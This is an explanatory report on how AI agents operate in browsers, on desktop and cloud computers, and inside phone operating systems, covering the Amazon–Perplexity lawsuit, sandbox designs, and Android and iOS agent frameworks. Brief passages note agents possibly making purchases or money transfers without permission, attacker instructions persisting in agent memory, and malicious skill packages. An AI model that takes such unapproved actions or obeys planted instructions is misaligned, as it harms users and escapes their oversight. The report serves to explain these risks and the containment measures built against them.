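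Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that the "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon argued that the customer's permission was not enough, because Amazon owned the store and had refused access. It also argued that the Assistant put customers' data at risk and might not find them the best price.

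Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying people the right to "hire labor", CX Dive reported. On this argument, customers who may shop for themselves may also have an assistant do it. In court, Perplexity added that its own computers never connected to Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website.

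The two sides also disagreed about autonomy. Amazon argued that the Assistant acted autonomously, under the direction of Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity was therefore responsible for what it did. Perplexity, the defendant, called the Assistant "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in March 2026, although she thought it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon". According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, she ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

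At the hearing in June, Eric Tung, one of the appeals judges, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key and that Perplexity might then be entering Amazon's computers, in remarks reproduced by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

On 4 August the court lifted the order, in an opinion that Smith wrote for all three judges. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool and considered who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the browser on the customer's machine exchanged data with Amazon. On the evidence before it, the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

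This reading had further support because the law is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too, because its expert had linked only one of the security risks to a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

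The decision does not establish that a user's permission is enough, because the court found that Perplexity had probably not gained access and so never decided whose permission it would have needed. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. In Perplexity's case, the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court had simply assumed there that the company had access.

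The legal result depends on where the browser runs. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' sites. A remote browser makes that kind of connection. If Perplexity had run the same model in a remote browser, with the same instruction from the same customer, it would have had a weaker defence, even though it would have had no more control over each click. Identifying what chooses the actions therefore doesn't settle who entered the site in the legal sense.

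The opinion also leaves Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service, and it doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision stands, and the case continues in the lower court.

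On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could be important because the August decision applied only to the evidence then before the court. The judges left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that would mean Perplexity itself gains access.

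### Admission on the website's terms

A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

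Amazon says it wants agents to work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. This is partly reasonable, because a shop has to deal with the complaints and fraud when an agent gets something wrong. But Amazon also sells advertising on the pages that agents skip, and it has shopping agents of its own. In 2025 it began testing "Buy For Me", which buys goods from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon was talking to possible partners about outside agents.

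Other sites are preparing to admit agents by offering functions through WebMCP. For example, the surgery could let any patient's agent move an appointment, while Amazon might admit only agents from companies it has contracts with. Amazon would then need a reliable way to tell one agent from another.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

Kang, Jeong and colleagues showed in *Whose Agent Are You?* (June 2026) that a site can often do this without the agent's cooperation. They built a website and sent six agents to it, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, along with human visitors and traditional *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages automatically. They recorded the timing and technical details of each visitor's requests, how its browser set up the encrypted connection, and its clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

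Some pages contained small tests. On one, a button appeared only when the mouse pointer moved over a panel, but an agent that reads the page's code might find the button without moving the pointer. On another, the labels in the code for a quiz's answer buttons didn't match the text on the screen, so an agent that relies on the code might choose a different answer from one that looks at a screenshot.

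The combined recordings were enough to identify the six agents, the people and the crawlers with 100% accuracy. No single kind of evidence was enough for every agent. For instance, Claude and Gemini sent almost identical technical details but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently. Identification also took time. After three requests, the F1 score was only a little above 0.6, so a site blocking agents that early would make many mistakes.

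The perfect score comes from testing a small set of known agents on a site designed to tell them apart. A shop would get visits from agents the classifier had never seen, and from new versions of familiar ones. An agent in the customer's own browser might also be harder to recognise, because its connection could look like the customer's, leaving only its behaviour as evidence. A shop that blocked every visitor with unusual habits could also lock out people who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader, since they may not move a mouse at all.

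## Agents on desktop and cloud computers

After a browser agent moves the dentist's appointment, it may download a receipt to a folder on the user's computer. An agent with access to the whole desktop can use other programs as well as the browser, so it can open that folder, copy the amount into a spreadsheet and attach the receipt to an insurance claim in an email program.

A desktop agent can read files that have never been online, such as old tax returns and half-finished letters. It can also use any installed program, including accounting software too old to have a web version or an API. If it has access to a shell, it can install new programs or write its own.

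### How a shell adds to the action space

Suppose a user has 300 photographs in HEIC, a format iPhones use, and a printing website accepts only JPEG. An agent whose only functions are list_files, rename_file and move_file can change every ".heic" to ".jpg", but the files' contents stay the same, so the website will probably reject them. A better model wouldn't help, because no sequence of these functions converts an image.

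A second agent has a shell on a Linux computer. It can type:

```
sudo apt install -y libheif-examples
for f in *.heic; do heif-convert "$f" "${f%.heic}.jpg"; done
```

The first line downloads and installs a set of image tools. The second runs one of them, heif-convert, on each photograph and saves the result under the same name with a new file extension. The agent's developers didn't have to foresee that anyone would need this. If the agent saves the second line as a small program called "tojpg", it can convert the next folder with a one-word command.

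The agent could have typed "heif-convert" from the start, but it would have got an error message. A shell accepts any text, and the agent itself can change which commands work. If an agent is given a fixed list of functions instead, only a developer can change which functions are available.

The agent can also schedule commands to run after it has stopped. Linux and macOS include cron, a program that runs commands at set times. One more line would make cron run "tojpg" every night without using the model again.

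What an agent can do through a shell depends on the computer's permissions and network access. Installing the tools takes administrator rights and an internet connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which works on the user's own machine. The sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and it blocks the network by default. Installing the tools would fail there, although a capable agent might be able to write a converter from scratch.

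### Where the agent runs

An agent can work directly on the user's desktop, in a separate workspace on the same machine, or on a virtual machine in the cloud. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, has used all three. Anthropic also makes Duet, an assistant that watches a user's accounts and is similar to Google's Gemini Spark. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

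| Placement | Cases | What the agent can reach | After the user logs off | What a mistake can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own desktop | Anthropic's computer use, OpenClaw | Apps the user approves; for OpenClaw, also files and a shell | Computer use stops when its app closes. Changed files and installed programs stay | Anything those apps or commands can change |
| A separate workspace on the same machine | Older Cowork sessions, Microsoft's agent workspace | Folders the user shares, and any connected services | Work needs the computer to be on. Changes to shared folders stay | Shared folders and connected services |
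| A virtual machine in the cloud | New Cowork sessions, Duet, Gemini Spark | Connected services and often the web; for Cowork, also the user's computer while the desktop app is open | Work continues. Cowork keeps the files it delivers and discards the rest | Connected services, and any local folders the user has connected |

### On the user's own desktop

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude first looks for a *connector* (an MCP server for a service such as Gmail or Slack), then tries a browser, and operates the desktop only if neither is suitable. On recent versions of macOS, it works in background windows by default, so the user can keep typing.

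Claude asks for permission before it uses each application. Anthropic blocks some by default, including trading and cryptocurrency apps, and the user can block more. But permission for one application can have effects in another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can hide that window from Claude, but the page still loads, and that may be enough to confirm an unwanted subscription, for example.

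Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude's clicks on the desktop don't go through the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. Claude's training discourages risky steps such as transferring money, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may sometimes take them anyway. The company advises people to keep computer use away from banking and health apps.

OpenClaw has more access to the computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. Li and colleagues describe a background process that connects a language model to the operating system. The owner sends instructions from a phone through WhatsApp or Telegram, and the agent carries them out with shell commands, file operations and calls to other services. By late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing program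 code, more than any other software project. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users.

OpenClaw's owners can also install "skills", packages that give the agent new abilities, from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill extends the action space much as the image converter did, but a stranger may have written it. In its first audit, the firm Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious, and the number of known malicious skills later reached 1,184. Li and colleagues trace OpenClaw's worst security problems to the features that made it easy to use, including its broad system access and a marketplace open to anyone. They compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and was secure enough for a large company.

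### In a separate workspace on the same machine

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, the agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's Mac. It could see only two folders on the computer, one the user had chosen and one that held Claude's settings, so it could not read the user's saved passwords.

Anthropic chose this design because of who would use Cowork. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can judge a shell command before they approve it. An office worker might see this request:

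```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

The command deletes every file ending in ".tmp" from the current folder and its subfolders. This could be harmless or could destroy a week's work, and the office worker has no good way to tell which. In a virtual machine, the command can't reach anything outside the shared folder, so the worker doesn't have to judge whether it is safe.

Files inside the folder are still at risk. Cowork offers three kinds of access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last would stop the agent from deleting a spreadsheet but presumably not from saving an empty one over it. Cowork also asks the user before permanently deleting a file, but it may not ask before overwriting one, since that presumably doesn't count as deletion.

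At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later changed the design so that the loop runs directly on the user's computer, and only shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* adds that the loop itself reads and writes files in the connected folders, subject to the application's permission rules. An agent described as running in a virtual machine may therefore do much of its work outside it.

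The isolation also makes Cowork harder for companies to monitor. Their security software normally tracks every program on an employee's computer, but it can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but that is slower than live monitoring.

In late 2025 Microsoft began testing an "agent workspace" in Windows, which gave an agent its own account and desktop so that it could work while the user carried on in another session. The feature was off by default in that test version. The two accounts share an operating system, so the barrier between them is weaker than a full virtual machine. But separate accounts let Windows apply different file permissions to the agent and the user and record which of them changed a file, whereas an agent working in the user's account leaves much the same traces as the user.

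### On a cloud computer

Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers in July 2026. Since 6 October, all new Cowork tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on those servers, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says users can't switch back. Tasks that users had already started on their computers can finish on those computers. Anyone who wants to keep new tasks on their own machine has to use Claude Code.

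Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or company network, and its outgoing traffic passes through a separate program that allows only approved destinations. For large companies, network access is off by default.

A cloud agent doesn't depend on the user's computer, so it keeps working when the user closes their laptop. But when the session ends, the agent can lose useful tools as well as its mistakes. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, Cowork saves the files it delivers to the user but not its other working files. An image converter the agent had installed would disappear with the sandbox, so the agent would have to reinstall it for the next batch of photographs. On the user's own computer, the converter would stay until someone removed it.

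A cloud agent can still reach the user's computer. While the Claude desktop app is open, a cloud session can read and change files in folders the user has connected, control a browser and click on the screen. A single Cowork task might run its loop on a server, test code in a sandbox and edit a spreadsheet on the user's computer. Anthropic tells users that isolating the code "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Destroying the sandbox also doesn't undo actions taken outside it, such as emailing the wrong customer.

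When Cowork opens a local document in a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process it. For someone with confidential client files, this may matter more than a sandbox's protection against unintended commands.

MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* reports that OpenAI gives its coding agent, Codex, a browser inside the desktop app and gives ChatGPT Work one in the cloud. Claude Cowork's newer browser is also inside the desktop app. A user can direct it from a phone, but only while the computer is on and the app is open.

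### Agents that start work without a new request

A language model does nothing between calls, so an agent that seems to be always on needs ordinary software to start its loop. That software can run on a schedule, respond to an event, or keep checking an account for anything new.

Cowork has offered scheduled tasks since February 2026. The user writes an instruction once, such as "every Monday at nine, summarise last week's messages", and chooses how often it runs. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists hourly, daily, weekday and weekly schedules. Each run is a separate session in the cloud, so it can start while the user's computer is asleep.

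Claude Code can run scheduled tasks on the user's computer or in the cloud. According to Anthropic, local tasks have direct access to the user's files but run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Cloud tasks run at any time and can also start in response to an event on GitHub or a request from another program.

An agent that checks email every hour starts on a new message after half an hour on average, whereas one triggered by the message's arrival can start almost at once. Frequent runs also give rare mistakes more chances to happen. An hourly task runs 8,760 times a year, so a mistake that occurs in one run out of a thousand would happen about nine times a year, often with nobody watching.

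Anthropic recommends starting with low-risk scheduled tasks, such as summaries. It advises against scheduling anything that uses sensitive files, sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise hard to undo. Scheduled tasks also can't use bank accounts that a customer has linked to Claude. A customer who followed this advice would let the agent read unsupervised but would supervise nearly all of its important actions.

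Duet is meant to do more by itself. Anthropic opened it to a waiting list of US subscribers in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says the agent watches the user's connected apps through the day, sends a short briefing each morning and otherwise writes only when something needs attention. The agent therefore also decides what to leave out. A user can correct a clumsy draft sent for approval, but may never find out that the agent wrongly treated an email as unimportant.

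Duet works on its own computer and browser in the cloud. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), it has to ask before it sends a potentially sensitive message or deletes information, and it needs new approval for every payment and every account it creates. Some actions, including trading securities and moving money between bank accounts, are off limits even if the user approves. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background, so Duet can prepare a bill payment overnight but can't make it until the user approves.

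Duet has less control over the user's own machine than Anthropic's computer use, but it can work for longer without the user. Computer use can operate almost any approved program on the desktop but stops when the computer goes to sleep. Duet can sort email all night, for example, but can't open old accounting software.

Google's Gemini Spark resembles Duet. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026) describes Spark as an always-on cloud system closely tied to Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. It also connects to a growing list of outside services, such as Dropbox and GitHub. It can, for example, collect a day's email and sort it by priority.

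Agents like these need a memory that lasts from one task to the next, which creates problems. Pogorelec notes that if a user disconnects an app from Duet, the agent loses access to the app but keeps what it has remembered from it until the user resets the memory. Anthropic points out that an attacker's planted instruction can also outlast the session if it is saved in the agent's memory or working files, because it then loads again each time the agent starts.

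### Services that turn the agent away

Even with its user's full permission, a persistent agent needs other companies to grant it access. Grush found that Duet works well with Walmart, which has built an "Agent Gateway", but that Amazon has declined to build one. An agent that watches prices all night is of limited use without access to Amazon, the largest online shop.

Loosemore (2026), in *Duet is a polite agent*, reports that Duet adds "claude-agent" to the user-agent string its browser sends to every website. This makes the agent easy for websites to refuse. Loosemore approves and wants other companies' agents, including Meta's Muse, to do the same. The practice gives website owners the openness that Amazon demanded from Perplexity and Meta. But an agent that identifies itself may get into fewer sites in the short run, which gives other companies a reason not to follow.

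A service can avoid the problem by offering the agent a connector. When Loosemore asked Duet about rubbish collections, it used a connector called WhenIsBins and didn't need to visit a council website. Loosemore had added WhenIsBins to Claude's directory a couple of days earlier.

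## Agents in phone operating systems

Phones restrict agents more than browsers or desktop computers do. Most desktop programs run with the user's own rights, so an agent that saves a dentist's receipt can usually also open the tax return in the next folder. Android and iOS give each app private storage that other apps can't read. If a patient used the dentist's app instead of the website, an assistant on the same phone couldn't open the app's files or press its "Reschedule" button.

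An app can reach outside its own area only in ways that the operating system provides, and the maker of the operating system decides which apps may use them. Users can grant some permissions themselves, such as access to the camera or contacts, but they generally can't choose any assistant they like and let it operate their other apps in the background.

Google is building two ways for assistants to work in other apps on Android. *Computer Control* lets an assistant tap through an app's ordinary screens, and *AppFunctions* lets an app's developer offer functions for an assistant to call. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the developer is in control with AppFunctions, and the phone's preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

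### How Computer Control operates an app

Gemini can use Android's Computer Control to reorder someone's usual curry only because the phone's manufacturer installed Gemini and Android gives it a special permission. Only apps with an approved *signing certificate* can hold that permission, according to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025). Developers sign their apps with a secret key, and the certificate lets a phone check that an app comes from the holder of that key.

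Gemini then requests a session from Android and lists the apps it would operate. Google's *Android Computer Control* limits each session to six apps, used one after another, and allows only one active session at a time. Android itself shows the user a permission dialog. In *android intelligent os core modules*, a reading of Android's source code, utzcoz (2026) found that this dialog has three choices: allow once, always allow, or don't allow. The phone must also be unlocked when a session starts.

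If the user agrees, Android opens the delivery app on a *virtual display*, a screen that exists only in software. The app runs on the phone as usual, with the user's login and saved addresses, while the real screen stays free. Google introduced the underlying system in 2022, and one of its uses was showing a phone's apps on a laptop. In its strict setting, a session can open only the apps that the assistant named. Android also keeps its own permission screens out of the session, so an assistant can't approve a request for more access by tapping "Allow".

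Gemini then follows the usual loop of taking a screenshot of the virtual display, choosing an action and sending a simulated tap, swipe or text. In the March 2026 code that utzcoz read, Android signals that the screen has settled two seconds after a tap, 2.5 seconds after a swipe and three seconds after an app opens. An assistant that relied on this signal would wait at least 43 seconds in total during an order that took one app launch and 20 taps. The timers, which the code describes as temporary, don't detect whether a page has loaded, so a slow restaurant menu could still leave Gemini with an out-of-date screenshot.

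The user can watch this in a *live view*, a copy of the virtual display. According to Android Authority, resizing the original display could make the app restart mid-task, but resizing the copy doesn't affect the app. The user can also take over and tap the buttons.

Gemini hands the task back to the user at the checkout page, and if the user doesn't pay, the items may stay in the basket. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists other steps where Gemini may hand the task back, including signing in, creating an account and entering a password. Gemini also aims to ask for confirmation before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address.

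Computer Control lets the assistant hand control to the user, but the assistant has to recognise when to do so. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and tells users they are responsible for what it does. The stop before payment is therefore less reliable than the limit on which apps Gemini can open, because Android enforces that limit without relying on Gemini's judgement.

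### Google's list of allowed apps

Android also checks the target app. Google sends phones a list of the apps that Gemini may operate from its servers, and Siddiqui found this list in November 2026. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17, up from 106 two days earlier. Phones running Canary, an early test version of Android, received the same 114 plus 20 test entries.

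The feature started in March with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks, and in July Google said it covered more than 40. Most of the latest additions were for Australia and Canada, where Google had not yet launched the feature.

Each entry pairs an app's internal name with its signing certificate. If someone distributed a fake version of the food-delivery app Zomato under the real app's internal name, the certificate wouldn't match and Gemini couldn't operate it. Because the list comes from a server, Google can presumably add or remove an app without any action by its developer or the phone's owner.

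Siddiqui tested the list by asking Gemini to order food from a nearby restaurant on Zomato. Gemini first navigated out of a dark mode settings screen. It then searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the right portion size and added it to the basket with a free dessert. It left the payment to Siddiqui.

Gemini couldn't have placed the same order on Zomato's rival Swiggy because Swiggy wasn't on the list, even though a model that can find a dish in one delivery app can probably find it in another. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list, but Gemini couldn't yet operate them directly. The list also appeared on older Pixel phones that don't support the feature.

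Singh asked Gemini to find Uber rides to the airport and check whether prices were unusually high, a task that didn't involve buying anything. Gemini compared the types of car and reported that no surge pricing applied. Singh found it less frustrating when Gemini worked through the screen than when it used its connectors to other apps. This is only one reviewer's impression, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that missing functions can limit an agent more than clicking does.

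### Functions that Android apps offer

AppFunctions work much like the functions on an MCP server, but they run inside the app on the phone, so the developer doesn't need to maintain a separate server. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks for a reminder to pick up a package at work at 5 pm. The assistant finds the createTask function in a reminder app and sends it a title, a time and a place.

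An early version on Samsung's Galaxy S26 let people ask Gemini for pictures of their cat from the phone's photo gallery. The photos appeared inside Gemini, without the user opening the gallery (McCullough, 2026, *The Intelligent OS*). By May, the messaging app KakaoTalk was testing functions for sending messages and starting voice calls (McCullough, 2026, *Building for the Intelligence System on Android*).

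Developers have to join a preview of Google's Connected Apps Platform before Gemini can use their apps' functions. Diaz (2026) reported on the preview in October in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*. Before publication, only testers chosen by the developer can use an app's functions through Gemini.

Android also restricts who can call these functions. Any app can call its own, but only authorised system assistants can call those of other apps. From Android 17 onwards, an app can't tell which assistant is calling because, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, Android replaces the caller's name with an empty string. A shop can switch off a function for everyone, but it can't accept calls from Gemini and refuse them from a rival that Android has also authorised. Amazon wants to make that kind of distinction between agents on its website.

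An app that offers functions to Gemini may also limit what Gemini can do in it. Gemini uses a connected app's functions when they can complete the task, and Google's help page says screen automation won't work on apps that are available this way. If such an app lacked a function, Gemini couldn't tap a button on the screen instead, as an agent in a browser often can.

### App Intents and Siri AI

On the iPhone, the new version of Siri also relies on actions that apps declare through a framework called *App Intents*. Apple (2026) explained at a question-and-answer session for developers that an action has to fit one of its *app schemas* before Siri AI can use it fully. A schema is a ready-made definition of a common action or kind of content, such as a calendar event.

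One developer asked what to do with a time-tracking app whose features didn't quite match the schemas for timers or calendars. Apple's engineers suggested adopting the parts that fitted and writing custom actions for the rest. Custom actions work in the Shortcuts app and several other places on the phone, and a developer can give them a set phrase for Siri. But users can phrase a Siri request freely and ask follow-up questions only if the action uses a schema. Another developer noted that there was no schema for finance.

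Apps with no suitable schema can still use two general ones, one for searching the app and one for opening an item in it. In an example from Apple's engineers, a user asks Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app. Siri opens the app's search, and the user continues the order from there. Gemini did more of the work for Siddiqui's dinner, choosing the portion and filling the basket.

Apple's own software decides which app's action to run. A developer at the session pointed out that one company's app can't directly run another's intents, and asked whether an app could coordinate other apps. The engineers replied that the system now coordinates apps, and that only the system can use the content an app indexes for Siri. This protects the content from other apps, but it also prevents other companies from building an assistant with the same access.

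In June 2026 Apple planned to release Siri AI later that year as a beta in English, for the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union, although people there could use it on a Mac, and it would not be available in China until Apple had dealt with regulatory requirements.

### Consent, reach and what breaks

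| | Computer Control | AppFunctions | App Intents with Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Google, the phone's manufacturer and the user | The app's developer, Google and the user | The app's developer, within schemas that Apple defines |
| What the assistant can reach | Most of what an allowed app shows on its screens | Functions that the developer has declared | Actions and content that fit a schema |
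| If the app's screens change | The model has to understand the new screens | Calls still work | Actions still work |
| If a declared action disappears | No direct effect | Calls to it fail | Siri can no longer run it |
| Availability | Beta on recent Pixel and Galaxy phones in the US, South Korea, Britain, India and Japan | Beta on Android 16 and later, with Gemini access through a developer preview | English beta planned in June 2026 for later that year, with iPhones in the EU and all devices in China excluded at first |

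According to Google's guide to Computer Control, apps need no changes, and the guide includes no step for developers to consent. Google may still have asked some of them privately, since McCullough calls the first food and ride companies "partners". Through AppFunctions and App Intents, an assistant can act in an app only if the developer has written code for it to call.

Users can see less of what happens in a function call because there is no screen to watch. Android partly makes up for this by keeping a log, which, in the code that utzcoz read, recorded which assistant used which app and when, and kept each entry for seven days. Someone can use a log to find out afterwards why a message went to the wrong person, but they would need a live view to have a chance of stopping it.

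If the curry app's developer splits the order page into two, Gemini would see the new page through Computer Control and could probably work out what to press. A function for reordering meals wouldn't be affected. If the developer instead leaves the screens alone and makes "portion size" a required input of that function, a call without it would return an error, and the assistant would have to read the new description and try again. That change wouldn't affect Computer Control.

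If an app's signing certificate changed, the app would no longer match its entry on Google's list, even if it looked and worked exactly as before. Gemini couldn't operate the app until Google updated the entry.

### The older route through accessibility services

Before Computer Control, the main way for one Android app to operate another was through an *accessibility service*. Android offers these services for people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen. Once the user turns one on in the phone's settings, it can read the text and buttons in other apps and press them for the user. Screen readers need this access, and agents can use it too.

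In a 2025 video, Google demonstrated Project Astra, its experimental assistant, operating an Android phone. Astra found a document online, scrolled through it for a piece of information and then searched YouTube for related videos. According to Android Authority, the prototype recorded the screen with an Android feature and sent its taps through the accessibility system. Google played the agent's part of the video at double speed.

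Astra and its user shared one screen, so the user could do little else with the phone during such a task. An incoming call or an alarm could cover the button that Astra was about to press. Computer Control avoids this problem by using a virtual display.

An accessibility service doesn't need to be on Google's list of assistants, and it isn't limited to 114 apps. But a person who turns one on so that an agent can order dinner may also let it read their bank balance and private messages. Computer Control asks the user about particular apps and can confine a session to them, which is safer for the user but gives Google much more control over who can offer an assistant. Apple doesn't give other companies' apps an equivalent way to control the iPhone.

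### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried to put an agent on phones without first getting the agreement of the developers whose apps it would operate. The agent was an assistant based on ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and was built into the Nubia M153, a phone from one of the manufacturer ZTE's brands. It had system-level permissions, so it could read screens and tap in the background. ByteDance and ZTE released a preview version on 1 December 2025.

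The next day, WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, logged out some people after Doubao had operated it, 符 (2026) reports in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. On 3 December ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat. Users of the shopping app Taobao also had trouble logging in or had to prove that they were human, and some banking apps displayed warnings. On 5 December ByteDance restricted Doubao's use in finance apps, games and apps that pay people for repeated activity.

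WeChat denied taking any specific action against Doubao and suggested that the assistant might have triggered its existing security checks. This is plausible because such checks look for unusual logins and automated behaviour. In either case, permission from the user and the phone's manufacturer wasn't enough, because an app like WeChat does much of its work on its company's servers, which can end a login whatever the phone allows.

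ByteDance changed its approach for the consumer version. It launched the assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). The new Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with it two days later. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). 罗's *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (2026) reports that the protocol lets developers refuse all automation or only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content.

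SAEP started with a 30-day notice period in which Doubao could operate another company's app only if that app's developer had agreed. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) explains that ByteDance would then gradually open up any app whose developer hadn't refused, according to how risky the app was. Developers can still refuse later. SAEP is ByteDance's own policy, so it doesn't bind other companies' assistants.

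When the notice period ended on 14 October, many of China's most popular apps had refused. The published list grew during the day to 155 apps, including 66 linked to Tencent, which owns WeChat, and 23 linked to Alibaba, which owns Taobao. It also included apps from banks and the three big phone networks, and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use all of these apps on the phone by hand.

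Google's list names the apps that Gemini may operate, while ByteDance's names the ones that Doubao may not:

Gemini's apps = installed and on Google's list and approved by the user

Doubao's apps = installed and not refused by the developer

Suppose a phone has 80 apps, and 10 are on Google's list while 20 have refused Doubao access. Gemini could operate at most 10 of the apps, and Doubao could eventually operate up to 60. But if the 20 include the owner's messaging, payment, shopping and banking apps, the other 60 may not help much with an errand. *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) concluded in September that most apps did not yet give the agent access.

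ByteDance's list doesn't give the developers' reasons for refusing, but 吕 (2026) suggests several in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*. Messaging apps hold private conversations, shops have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds, and competitive games have to keep out software that plays for people. These concerns are reasonable but don't explain every refusal equally well. DeepSeek and Kimi compete with Doubao, and a shop may not want customers to start their search in another company's assistant.

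Tencent is also preparing its own way for agents to use WeChat. In June 2026 it began letting developers of *mini programs*, small apps that run inside WeChat, open their services to AI. The first to test this included the food-delivery company Meituan and the ride service Didi. Tencent is also working with phone makers such as Honor so that their assistants can use some of WeChat's features with authorisation. Tencent therefore doesn't object to agents in general, but it wants developers to decide what an agent can call, much as Google does with AppFunctions.

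Refusing automation hasn't ended the technical conflict. On 24 September, some NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance replied that Doubao hadn't performed any operations on Tencent's game systems. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026), nobody had confirmed the cause by mid-October. If the game was reacting to the phone itself, an app's defences can affect people who aren't using the agent.

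### What other companies' assistants can do

Most assistants come from companies that don't have a phone manufacturer as a partner. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Android users can make it their default assistant, so that it opens in place of Gemini. But as of 27 November 2026, it could only hold a spoken conversation or answer in text, according to *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026). It couldn't, for example, order a curry by tapping through a delivery app.

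Mehta and AssembleDebug also found signs of new features in the app's code. All of the following were unreleased and may never reach users:

- making phone calls, and looking up contacts and recent calls
- reading and sending text messages
- pausing, resuming or skipping music through Android's notification access
- reading the current screen to answer a question about it
- using one of OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots, as the phone's assistant, possibly even while the phone is locked

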